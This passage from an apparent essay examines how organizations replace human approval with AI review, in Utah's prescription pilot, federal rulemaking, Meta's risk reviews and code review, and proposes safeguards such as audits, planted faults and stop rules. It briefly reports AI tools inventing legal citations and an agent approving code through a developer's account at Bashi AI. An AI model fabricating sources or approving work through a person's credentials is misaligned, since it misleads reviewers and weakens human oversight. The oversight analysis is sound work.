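The program went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on January 6. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. It argued that each renewal requires a clinical judgment and asked the state to suspend the program immediately.

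The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. This was a good answer to the claim that patients were already at risk, but it did much less to address the board's objection to AI renewals as such. The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised that objection again in June, arguing that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to use without a physician's approval at the time of each renewal.

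The board and the state have since formed a working group. Seven months in, the program was still in its first phase, so physicians were reviewing every renewal in advance. Utah had authorized relaxed review but had not yet put it into practice. The contract's first term was due to end in October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the state.

Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a review of 10% of cases, while the contract requires physicians to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. If each patient had one renewal, physicians would review 1,000 renewals under the contract and about 100 under Fierce Healthcare's description.

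Utah has extended the approach to other work. A second company, Legion Health, has a similar agreement for renewals, described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. A third, Nolla Health, may use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription in advance for only the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them.

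The policy office describes a stricter process for pilots of this kind. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over "hundreds of cases" before advance review can end. 100 patients seem unlikely to provide that many cases.

Moving from renewals to first prescriptions within a year is a substantial extension, even though acne creams are less dangerous than many of the drugs Doctronic can renew. The change doesn't fit the definition of drift, because officials signed a separate agreement and published its limits. But the state's slides mention about 40 new pilot proposals, so officials will face many more such decisions.

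### Regulations drafted by AI

The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that the department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft these rules. ProPublica based its report on internal records and interviews with six employees.

At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gemini produced a sample notice during the session, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The presenter was not very worried about errors, because staff would correct them. One employee concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product".

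Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The goal was to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can take months or years. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it. It did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

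The formal checks remain. Staff still edit the draft, the White House reviews it, and the law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules. But people who proofread a fluent draft can skip much of the work of figuring out how the regulation fits the evidence and existing law, which they would have to do if they wrote it themselves. The department has also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left who could spot a subtle mistake.

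Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try AI tools, though with a lot of skepticism. A model that drafts routine passages could leave experts more time for the difficult ones, but Zerzan's deadline suggests that the department may not give them that time.

So far, there are mostly warnings about the consequences. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) relays a warning from former federal officials that courts could overturn actions associated with AI. These concerns are reasonable, but they are predictions about what courts might do and don't show that AI has made any particular rule worse.

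### Product risk reviews at Meta

Meta had human assessors examine new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and a feature could not launch without their approval. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision and a list of requirements from an AI system. The team then confirms that it has met them.

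Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex issues. The documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since a sensitive area can include many low-risk changes. But a change's category can be a poor guide to the damage it could do, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

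This system is easier to mislead than RADAR because its risk assessment depends on how a team describes its own product, while RADAR's AI reviewer reads the code itself. A team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to play down the risks, and even an honest team may overlook some. NPR reported on the change while it was still under way, so its report can't show whether more harmful features got through.

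### Invented citations

In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on an automated system for penalizing welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

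Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. It did not confirm that the tool had caused the errors, though invented sources are a well-known fault of language models. The department said the report's recommendations were unaffected. That may be right, but readers had less reason to trust the rest of the report once they knew nobody had properly checked its sources.

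In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge in New York for a filing that contained citations invented by AI. Opposing lawyers had found the errors. The firm acknowledged that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a second review had also missed the errors.

Both cases look like carelessness. There is no sign that either firm had decided to accept unverified citations, and one bad document can't show whether its reviewers used to be more thorough. Telling an isolated failure from a gradual decline in checking would require a series of comparable documents, checked in the same way. Utah and Meta, by contrast, deliberately changed who has to approve the work. The Department of Transportation falls in between, because its leaders lowered the standard they expected without removing a check.

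### How these checks differ from code review

A software team can often revert a bad change within minutes. Mistakes in medicine, privacy and regulation can be harder to reverse and therefore tend to do more harm, which makes advance review more worthwhile. In the second phase of Utah's pilot, a patient could take a dose, which can't be undone, before a physician looks at the renewal. Meta can withdraw a feature but can't recover private data that the feature has exposed. Correcting a published regulation can require another round of rulemaking.

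Waiting for review can also do more harm in medicine than in software, since a patient may run out of heart medication before a physician approves a renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Pavelle has a commercial interest in these figures, and faster renewals would solve only part of the problem.

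Automated tests can do less outside software. A program can check for known drug interactions or confirm that a cited case exists, and such a check would probably have caught the invented sources in both documents. It is much harder to test automatically whether a real case supports a lawyer's argument or whether a regulation is well reasoned, so mistakes of this kind may go unnoticed if nobody reads the work closely.

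Failures are also harder to count. Developers usually leave a record when they revert a change, but a patient harmed by a bad renewal may see a different doctor months later, and neither may connect the harm to the renewal. In its third phase, Doctronic would then depend heavily on the monthly sample to find dangerous renewals. If ten of the AI's 10,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a random 5% sample would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten. Utah's pharmacists provide another check, since they can see which renewals come from AI and refer any of them to a physician.

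Professionals may also be personally responsible for what they sign. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, and a judge can punish them if they haven't. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to check than most code reviewers have, but it did not prevent the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing.

In Utah, a licensed physician's name appears on every AI prescription renewal, and the policy office states that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched". But in the contract, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, which gives the physician less reason to worry about what they are signing.

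Patients keep their right to sue. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind the AI would be responsible for its mistakes the way a prescribing doctor normally is.

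## What auditors, standards and laws require of an approval

Utah had to waive a state rule before an AI system could renew prescriptions, because the rule reserved that decision for a licensed practitioner. Most software companies need no such waiver, because the rules they follow usually require them to control changes and prove that they do, but don't specify who or what must give the approval.

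Four sets of rules matter most. SOC 2, the audit Bashi AI was preparing for, is voluntary, but business customers often ask for it before they trust a supplier with their data. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a US law on financial reporting by public companies. PCI DSS is the security standard for organizations that handle payment cards. SLSA is a voluntary standard for protecting software from tampering while it is being built.

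| Rule | What it requires | Must a person other than the author approve? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A controlled process for changes, including approval | Not in the criteria, but often in the company's own controls |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Effective controls over financial reporting | The Act has no rule on code review |
| PCI DSS | Code review, manual or automated, before release | Yes, if the review is manual |
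| SLSA Level 4 | Agreement by "two or more trusted persons" | Yes, with an exception for some robots |

### SOC 2 and the controls a company writes for itself

SOC 2 auditors work from the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), published by the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. Criterion CC8.1 calls for the organization to authorize, document, test and approve changes, but doesn't require the approver to be a person. Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) explains that the criteria don't define the controls. Each organization writes its own, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria.

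The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which describe what good controls usually cover. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, interprets the 2022 revision of these points to mean that "no one can approve or test their own work". However, AAFCPAs (2023), another audit firm, notes that an organization can satisfy a criterion without addressing every point of focus. Separation of duties is therefore a strong expectation, but a company can try to persuade its auditor that another control does the same job.

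An organization's own wording may be stricter than the criteria. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, states in its description of controls that "changes can only be approved by individuals separate from those making the change". An AI reviewer is not an individual in any ordinary sense, so METR would have to rewrite this control before relying on AI approval. Bashi AI faced the same difficulty because it planned to tell its auditor that someone other than the author had approved every change.

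A Type 1 report like METR's covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 audit also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often by checking a sample of changes. It is therefore more likely to reveal that a company adopted AI approval without updating its written controls.

Compliance staff don't seem to regard it as settled whether SOC 2 requires a human to approve every change. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other customers of Vanta, which sells compliance software, whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver for some changes, and how to stop Vanta's automated test from flagging such merges as failures. Buying a certified tool doesn't settle the question either. Amp, a coding agent, is SOC 2 Type II certified, but the certification covers Amp's own systems, not how its customers approve the code it writes.

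### Sarbanes-Oxley and Meta's exclusion

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Programs calculate many of the figures in a company's accounts, and an auditor can't rely on a calculation that anyone could have altered without permission. Auditors therefore test how the company authorizes changes to those programs, although the Act doesn't mention pull requests or reviewers.

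Meta's RADAR system, which merges low-risk changes without human review, excludes code that falls under this law, though the law does not require the exclusion. Meta could argue that a risk score, an AI review and a record of each decision together form an effective control. But it would have to convince its auditor, and a public company must disclose any material weakness in these controls to investors, so saving some reviewers' time is probably not worth the risk.

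The exclusion also requires Meta to know which code affects its accounts. A change to a shared library could alter how a billing program rounds numbers, even if nobody has marked the library as financial code.

### PCI DSS and the word "manual"

PCI DSS requires organizations to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release, whether manually, automatically or both. A separate requirement, which applies only to manual reviews, sets out who must do them. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard's text, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding. Management must also review and approve the changes.

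The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can include anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review therefore involves at least three people, but the review requirement sets no minimum for an automated one. A company that replaces its human reviewers with an AI system could avoid the independence rule entirely.

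An AI review could satisfy the PCI DSS rule on code review, but a person would probably still have to authorize the release. A separate requirement on change control calls for documented approval by authorized parties, which most readers would take to mean people.

Assessors may also be stricter than the standard. *Code Reviews*, a page the assessment company SecurityMetrics updated in November 2026, says code needs review "manually or automatically, by someone other than the original author". The current standard attaches that condition only to manual reviews. SecurityMetrics cites the requirement by its number in an earlier version of the standard, so the page may be out of date. But a company that plans to rely on this difference should ask its own assessor first.

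GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* (2023) interprets PCI DSS more loosely, arguing that it separates "functions and accounts, as opposed to people". It quotes guidance under which one developer may hold different accounts for development and for the live system. This is a fair reading of the rule on separating those environments, but it doesn't show that developers may review their own code. GitHub also sells AI tools and would benefit from a broader interpretation.

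Companies can also propose their own way of meeting a requirement. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, calls this the customized approach. The council distinguishes it from the exceptions allowed when a company can't comply as written. Schellman, an audit firm, says a company needs no business justification for the customized approach, although some requirements are excluded from it.

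The company must still achieve the requirement's stated objective. For manual code review, the objective is a process that nobody can bypass and that is "effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". To argue that an AI reviewer does this as well as manual review, a company would need to know how many vulnerabilities the AI reviewer misses, which most published figures on AI reviewers don't measure.

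### SLSA's two trusted persons

SLSA's *Source* requirements have four levels, and an organization can choose which level to meet. Level 3 requires it to use technical controls to enforce whatever rules it has set. Level 4 adds two-party review, in which two or more trusted persons must agree to each change. The standard defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes".

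A change meets this requirement if one trusted person submits it and another reviews it, or if two trusted persons review it. If a developer submits an agent's code as their own, one colleague's review is enough. If the agent submits the same code through its own account, two people have to review it, because the agent doesn't count as a trusted person. The stricter treatment makes sense, but it gives teams a reason to submit agents' work under people's names.

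The approval must also cover the final version. If an organization merges a change while the requirement is suspended, it can't claim unbroken enforcement and has to start again from a later version. A ten-second suspension, like the one at Bashi AI, would be long enough for this to apply.

SLSA lets an organization give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception. Its examples are Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories. A trusted robot acts in "explicitly defined contexts", and no single person can alter its identity or its program. A general exception for a coding agent would defeat the purpose of Level 4, which is to stop one person from changing software alone. Even if no single developer controls the agent's own program, a developer can control what the agent writes by changing the prompt. An exception for an agent that performs one fixed maintenance task would be easier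 to defend.

Even Level 4 can't guarantee that anyone reads the code, although the system must show reviewers clearly what would change.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this duty usually doesn't cover ordinary AI-written code. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules from August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for the products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates matter little for code review, because writing software is not a listed purpose.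 If a company uses an agent to write part of a hiring system, the finished system needs human oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each code change. For most uses of remote biometric identification, the article does require at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### How the companies' arguments hold up

Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require "a well-defined change management program, not specifically manual peer review". This is right about SOC 2, the only framework Vercel names, and broadly right about Sarbanes-Oxley. It is only partly right about PCI DSS, and wrong about Level 4 of SLSA, which is voluntary. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system from the beginning.

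Vercel also says its records have improved. Under mandatory review, 52% of approvals had no documentation, whereas every pull request now has a written risk assessment. An auditor can learn more from that than from an undocumented approval. But the assessment records why a change seemed safe enough to skip human review, not whether the code works. Vercel's classifier sorts changes by risk, so it would be hard to present as the search for vulnerabilities that PCI DSS requires. This may rarely matter at Vercel, since payment changes are supposed to go to a person.

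Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before it expanded AI approval, and says it worked with the firm to confirm that the process and its evidence meet the requirements of SOC 2, the security standard ISO 27001, the AI-management standard ISO 42001 and others. Asking early was sensible, because an auditor's objection is much easier to address before hundreds of changes have merged. But this is Intercom's account of the discussions, which is weaker evidence than an audit report covering a period when AI was approving changes.

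Intercom also argues that an auditor expects the same evidence whoever approves a change: "The 'who' may change, but the 'what' doesn't." This argument works only if Intercom's own controls allow an AI system to approve changes. Under a control like METR's, the auditor also has to check who approved the change. PCI DSS is not among the frameworks Intercom lists, and Schellman warns in its advice on that standard that complying with other frameworks is no substitute for meeting its requirements.

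Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, gives the most detailed account of its compliance work. It involved its compliance lead before any AI approval took effect and produced two documents for auditors. One matches each relevant control to a feature of the system and to evidence auditors can request. The other assesses 13 ways the system could fail, such as approving a malicious change or getting worse after a model upgrade.

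Rewind rated all 13 risks as low or minimal with its safeguards in place. It accepted in writing the risks with the worst potential consequences, reasoning that several independent safeguards would have to fail at once. This decision is more careful than those most companies have described. But Rewind assigned the ratings itself, and its safeguards may be less independent than it assumes, since AI reviewers can share blind spots. The company plans to compare reverts of AI-approved and human-approved changes every quarter, which would help test the ratings.

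Rewind also applied separation of duties more strictly than a simple reading of SOC 2 would require. Its AI can review a change that an agent wrote, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. That person can be the one who gave the agent its task and doesn't have to read the code, so the rule doesn't ensure that a second person has checked the work.

### GitHub's rule on work a person requested

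When someone asks Copilot's cloud agent to write code, GitHub requires another reviewer to approve the pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that the requester's approval "won't count toward the required number". Normally, any authorized reviewer except the author can approve a pull request. Because Copilot is the author in this case, that rule alone would let the requester approve the work.

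GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* words the rule more strictly. It says that someone who assigned Copilot to an issue can't approve the resulting pull request at all, though the practical effect is the same. The rule is sensible because the requester chose the task and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. GitHub can enforce it because it runs the agent and knows who started the work. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the requester appears as co-author of every saved edit. GitHub applies the same limitations to Claude and Codex when they run as agents on its service.

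GitHub usually has no such information about an agent on a developer's own computer. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that works on software security, warns that many developers let these agents act with the developer's full permissions. What GitHub can enforce then depends on the account the agent uses:

- If the agent submits code through the developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the author and blocks them from approving it. This works as well as the Copilot rule.
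- If the agent approves a colleague's code through the developer's account, GitHub records a valid approval by the developer. This is what happened at Bashi AI.
- If the agent submits code through a separate account of its own, GitHub sees the agent as the author. The developer who gave it the task can then approve the result, unless the team adds a rule against it.

Giving agents their own accounts makes the record more accurate but can weaken the separation of duties, so the team also needs to record who requested each change and not count that person's approval, as GitHub does for Copilot.

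Developers could use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, to approve their own changes. In January 2022, GitHub gave administrators a setting to prevent this, but left such approvals allowed by default so that existing workflows would not break (GitHub, 2022). In 2025, GitHub still described the pull request as a promise that "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it".

If administrators let Copilot's approval count, Copilot could apparently be the required second reviewer of its own code. The requester's approval still wouldn't count, even if only they had read the change.

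## Safeguards against further relaxation

SOC 2 and Sarbanes-Oxley audits mostly test whether a company follows the controls it has set. They do little to stop it from rewriting a control to exempt more work, so a company that wants to keep an exemption from spreading needs its own safeguards. These have to work when people are busy and nothing has gone wrong for months, because those conditions are what loosen review.

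Good engineering habits may not be enough to keep review from slipping. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports data from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams adopted AI tools. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than the rest. Osmani notes that nobody had decided to stop reviewing. Faros sells tools in this market, and if it counted pull requests rather than their share of the total, some of the rise reflects higher output. Still, the figures are a reason to prefer safeguards that don't depend on anyone remembering them.

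### Random audits

In an audit, a person reads a random sample of the changes that merged without human review. Anthropic audits its automatic approvals. According to Clinton, it logs the reasoning behind each one and has people review a "risk-weighted" sample, though he doesn't give the sample's size.

An audit's sample size limits what it can find. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a team that wants a 95% chance of finding at least one bad change needs to audit 299 changes if 1 in 100 is bad and 2,995 if 1 in 1,000 is, assuming the auditor recognizes every bad change. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the team needs to audit about twice as many, 598 and 5,990.

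A team that audits 25 changes a week would reach 299 in 12 weeks but would need more than two years to reach 2,995. Audits are therefore good at finding common problems but often miss rare disasters. They are more useful if the auditor also checks whether each change belonged in the exempted class, because a mislabeled change suggests the classifier may be unreliable even if the change itself is harmless.

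These numbers hardly depend on how many changes the team exempts. An audit of 299 changes is about as informative for a class of 3,000 as for one of 30,000. Anthropic samples a percentage, so the auditors' work grows as fast as the agents' output. Auditing a fixed number each week is easier to sustain, although the same fault rate does more total harm in a larger class.

A team that samples riskier changes more heavily finds more bad changes for the same effort, but it then has to correct for the weighting when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose 40 of 200 exempted changes look riskier than the rest. The team audits 20 of those and finds two bad ones, then audits 10 of the other 160 and finds none. The raw rate is 2 in 30, or 6.7%. But the team audited only half of the riskier changes, so the best estimate is four bad changes in 200, or 2%.

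If people review the sample before it merges, the team also gets the randomized comparison that Meta's evaluation of RADAR lacked.

Audits are easy to neglect because nobody is waiting for them, whereas an author waiting for an approval will complain about a delay. Audits also start to look pointless after months without a finding. Clinton warns that "the whole structure degrades" if nobody samples the agents' decisions. The best protection is to give busy people a reason to do the audits by making the exemption depend on them, so that software stops approving changes automatically when last week's audits are unfinished.

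### Planted faults

An audit may find nothing because the changes were sound or because the auditor skimmed them. A team can tell the difference by planting faults and counting how many the auditor catches.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener right away whether they caught it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. The planted images also make threats appear more often, which matters because, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains, people examine fewer objects in each image when threats are rare. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners who catch too few planted threats for retraining, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

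The method works only if the planted threats look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of the airport's planted-threat images. Screeners there caught 88% of planted threats. About a third of the images (34%) had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in trays (65%) than in images of bags (8%).

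Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose because screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic. But screeners may catch an odd-looking image more easily than a real threat, so the 88% could overstate how well they would detect real bombs, which the study did not measure.

Planted bugs could become unrealistic in the same way. A team that keeps reusing a few obvious ones will eventually be measuring whether reviewers remember them. Past incidents are a better source, if someone rebuilds each fault in current code. A planted bug is also more dangerous than an airport's projected gun, which exists only on a screen. The bug is working code, so the team needs an automatic block that prevents it from being merged even if the reviewer approves it.

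The catch rate is uncertain when few faults are planted. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. The catch rate can also be used to adjust audit results for missed faults. If auditors catch 80% of planted faults and find three bad changes in 300, the best estimate of the true rate of bad changes is 3 / (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%, rather than 1%.

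Software teams can rarely plant enough faults to make faults common in the code under review. If people review 200 changes a week, two planted faults make up only 1% of what they see. Reaching 10% would take about 22 a week, and reviewers would spend hours reading code that nobody intends to use. Planted faults are therefore mainly a way to measure how well human reviewers catch faults.

AI reviewers are much easier to test than human ones because a team can test them as often as it likes. paddo reports that the Claude Code team drops any change to its reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the reviewer's score on a test set of past incidents. This rule doesn't weaken under deadline pressure, but the test set can become less useful over time. If the team keeps adjusting the reviewer until it passes the same cases, the score will rise faster than the reviewer's ability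 to find new faults. The team could detect this by also scoring the reviewer on a separate set of cases that nobody uses for tuning.

### Trial periods

Before letting an AI reviewer approve anything, a team can run it alongside human reviewers and compare the results. Anthropic puts every new AI reviewer through this "shadow mode", in which people decide whether to accept its comments. Anthropic's security team also tries to get malicious changes past the reviewer.

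Checking the reviewer's comments shows only how often its objections are right, while the planted changes show what it misses. Without them, an organization could finish the trial very confident in a reviewer that overlooks half of the serious faults.

Clinton writes that the trial lasts "until trust is earned" but gives no numerical threshold for earning it. Anthropic used a similar approach for security reviews of new projects. Once its security team was confident that Claude judged risk accurately, it let project teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough. That may have been a sound decision, but without a stated threshold, a busy team could easily end a trial because it was tired of reading everything.

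Anthropic's Claude Approvals tool lets customers test the exemption policy. According to the tool's documentation, "observe mode" runs a check on each pull request that shows what the result would be under the policy but normally doesn't block anything. A team could use this mode to count how many changes would have merged without a second reader, and have people review those changes before it starts enforcing the policy.

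A good trial result becomes weaker evidence over time because the reviewer, the authors and the codebase all change. Organizations therefore have to keep running audits and planting faults after the trial ends.

### Stop rules

A stop rule states in advance which results will suspend an exemption. People who set the limit after seeing a bad month will be tempted to set it just above that month's figure.

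The limit should come from the record of similar changes that people reviewed. Low-risk changes cause few reverts, so a limit based on all changes will be far too loose, as Vercel's was. Suppose engineers used to revert 0.4% of a team's low-risk changes when people reviewed them, and the team now exempts 200 such changes a week. It should expect about three reverts in four weeks. If it suspends the exemption at seven, the rule performs as follows:

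| True revert rate | Chance that the rule suspends the exemption in a four-week period |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (no change) | 4% |
| 0.8% (doubled) | 46% |
| 1.2% (tripled) | 84% |

A doubled rate would probably go unnoticed in the first four weeks, but the chance of catching it rises to about 70% over eight weeks. A stricter limit would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms. Even with a limit of seven reverts, a team whose changes are no worse than before has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Suspension should therefore be a routine step that triggers an investigation. People will resist using a rule that implies someone has failed.

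Meta's 60-day record requirement for RACER acts as a stop rule for individual tasks, since a single incident makes a set of instructions ineligible. Adams and colleagues point out that if two sets of instructions made identical changes, RADAR would still block the one with a history of reverts. Meta can also pause automation for any use that causes an incident. Stopping one task disrupts little work, so there is less pressure to make an exception.

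Stop rules can loosen in two ways that are hard to notice. First, a team may recalculate its baseline every quarter from the exempted changes, so that a slow rise in reverts also raises the baseline. The team should keep the original baseline, from when people reviewed these changes. Second, reverts may fall because fewer people are looking at the code, which makes the rule less likely to trigger just as the risk grows. Audits and planted faults protect against this because they don't depend on somebody happening to find a problem.

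### Exemptions that expire

Most exemptions continue until someone ends them, and a busy team with a clean record has no reason to do so. If an exemption has an expiry date, the software needs human approval again after that date unless someone renews the exemption. Utah's agreement with Doctronic had an expiry date.

Each exemption also needs an owner who can suspend it and must answer for the results. At Ona, the engineering platform team owns the tool that classifies changes. The head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or the AI reviewer's instructions, or any switch to another AI model, according to Stark.

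This rule about models is sensible because the record that justifies an exemption applies only to the model that was reviewing at the time. A newer model may be better on average and still miss faults that the old one caught. The checks also need repeating when the model that writes the code changes, because a new coding model produces a different mix of changes for the reviewer to judge.

Version control can help enforce ownership. Claude Approvals keeps its policy in a file in the codebase, with a written purpose for each rule, so the team can see who changed a rule and when. But anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn the tool on, so the file needs its own required owner. The policy also needs careful wording because, according to the documentation, the author can count as one of the required people. If a rule requires only one person, a change may therefore get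 no second reader.

When exemptions have expiry dates, renewing them can become a formality. The renewal form should require data, such as how many audits the team completed, what the audits found and how many planted faults the reviewers caught. If the owner can't provide it, the exemption should lapse. The approver should be someone whose performance rating doesn't depend on the number of merged changes.

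### Separate accounts for agents

An organization that gives each agent its own account can tell an agent's approval from a person's, which Bashi AI could not do reliably from GitHub's records. It can also limit each agent's permissions. Anthropic's incident-response agent, for example, can only write documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live systems.

This safeguard holds up well however busy people are, because software can prevent an agent's approval from counting toward a requirement for human approval. Anthropic also sends every automatic approval, tool call and message between agents to its central security log, and treats agents as possible insider threats.

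The main weakness of giving agents their own limited accounts is that doing so is inconvenient. Letting a new agent use a developer's login is quicker than setting up an account with the right permissions, and adding a permission is quicker than removing one later. A team can limit both problems by making agent accounts easy to create and setting extra permissions to expire.

### Limits on reading and on change size

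Reviewers with too much to read will read less of it, so capping their workload protects every other safeguard that depends on their attention. Understanding Data's *Read Less Code, Not No Code* suggests basing a review budget on the software company SmartBear's figure of about 400 carefully read lines an hour. At that rate, a developer with five hours a week for review can read about 2,000 lines.

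The size of a change also affects how thoroughly reviewers read it. According to teaching notes on Tobias Dürschmid's website, which cite Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), reviewers mostly read a change from start to finish only if it is under about 175 lines. With bigger changes, they look for the core or start with the easy parts. Osmani reports that agents' pull requests were 51% larger on average in Faros's data, which makes thorough review harder. He recommends telling agents to submit small changes. At 400 lines an hour, an auditor would need about two and a half hours to review a change just under Ona's 1,000-line limit.

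A workload limit helps only if something else is cut back when reviewers reach it, and the best candidate is the agents' output. Meta's daily limits on RACER stop any single task from overloading the review queue. A team could go further and have agents stop submitting work whenever the queue passes a certain length. The limit would then take effect in the busiest weeks without a tired reviewer having to refuse a colleague.

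Managers may well raise such limits before a deadline. One exception does little harm, but a team that makes one every week has changed its policy. Recording each exception and who allowed it makes a pattern of exceptions visible when the exemption comes up for renewal.

### Staged release and fast reversal

Some bad changes will get through any review, so teams also limit the damage. The Claude Code team puts changes behind feature flags, which can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's own staff use the changes first, then customers on the "latest" version, then those on the "stable" one. Each change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems. Qing Wang and colleagues attribute part of the team's approach to heavy investment in undoing mistakes quickly, though they can't separate the effect of that investment on reverts and incidents from that of better models or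 better AI review.

Staged release works best against faults that show up quickly and often. A bug that crashes every machine, like CrowdStrike's, would be obvious within minutes, but a rarer one can go unnoticed. Suppose a product has a million daily users, and a bug affects one in 10,000 of them each day. If the team first releases the update to 1% of users for a day, the bug affects one person on average, and there is a 37% chance that it affects nobody. A user who does run into it may not report it.

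The first group to receive a release can also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's staff, for example, probably have newer computers than many of its customers and use them differently. After many smooth releases, people are also tempted to shorten the early stages or stop watching them, so software should enforce a minimum time for each stage and halt the release automatically if errors rise.

Reverting a change, however quickly, doesn't recover leaked customer data, recall a payment or restore records that have no backup. It also doesn't repair trust or help developers understand code they never read. A human should therefore review any change that could do irreversible harm before it merges, however low its predicted risk. The Claude Code team's list of files that always need a human approver fits this principle. If the automatic updater breaks, for example, the team may have no way to send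 customers the fix.

### Senior sign-off on everything

After a bad outage, people often propose having a senior person approve every change. This helps because it makes a named person with authority responsible for the result. That person may also notice that a project is a bad idea when a reviewer of individual lines would not.

The evidence that formal outside approval prevents failures is poor. DORA, a research program on software delivery, studied approval by senior managers and by change advisory boards, committees that approve changes before release. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that both slowed delivery, and that there was no evidence linking more formal outside review to fewer failed changes. The failure result is a correlation, and companies with riskier systems may choose stricter approval, which could hide a benefit.

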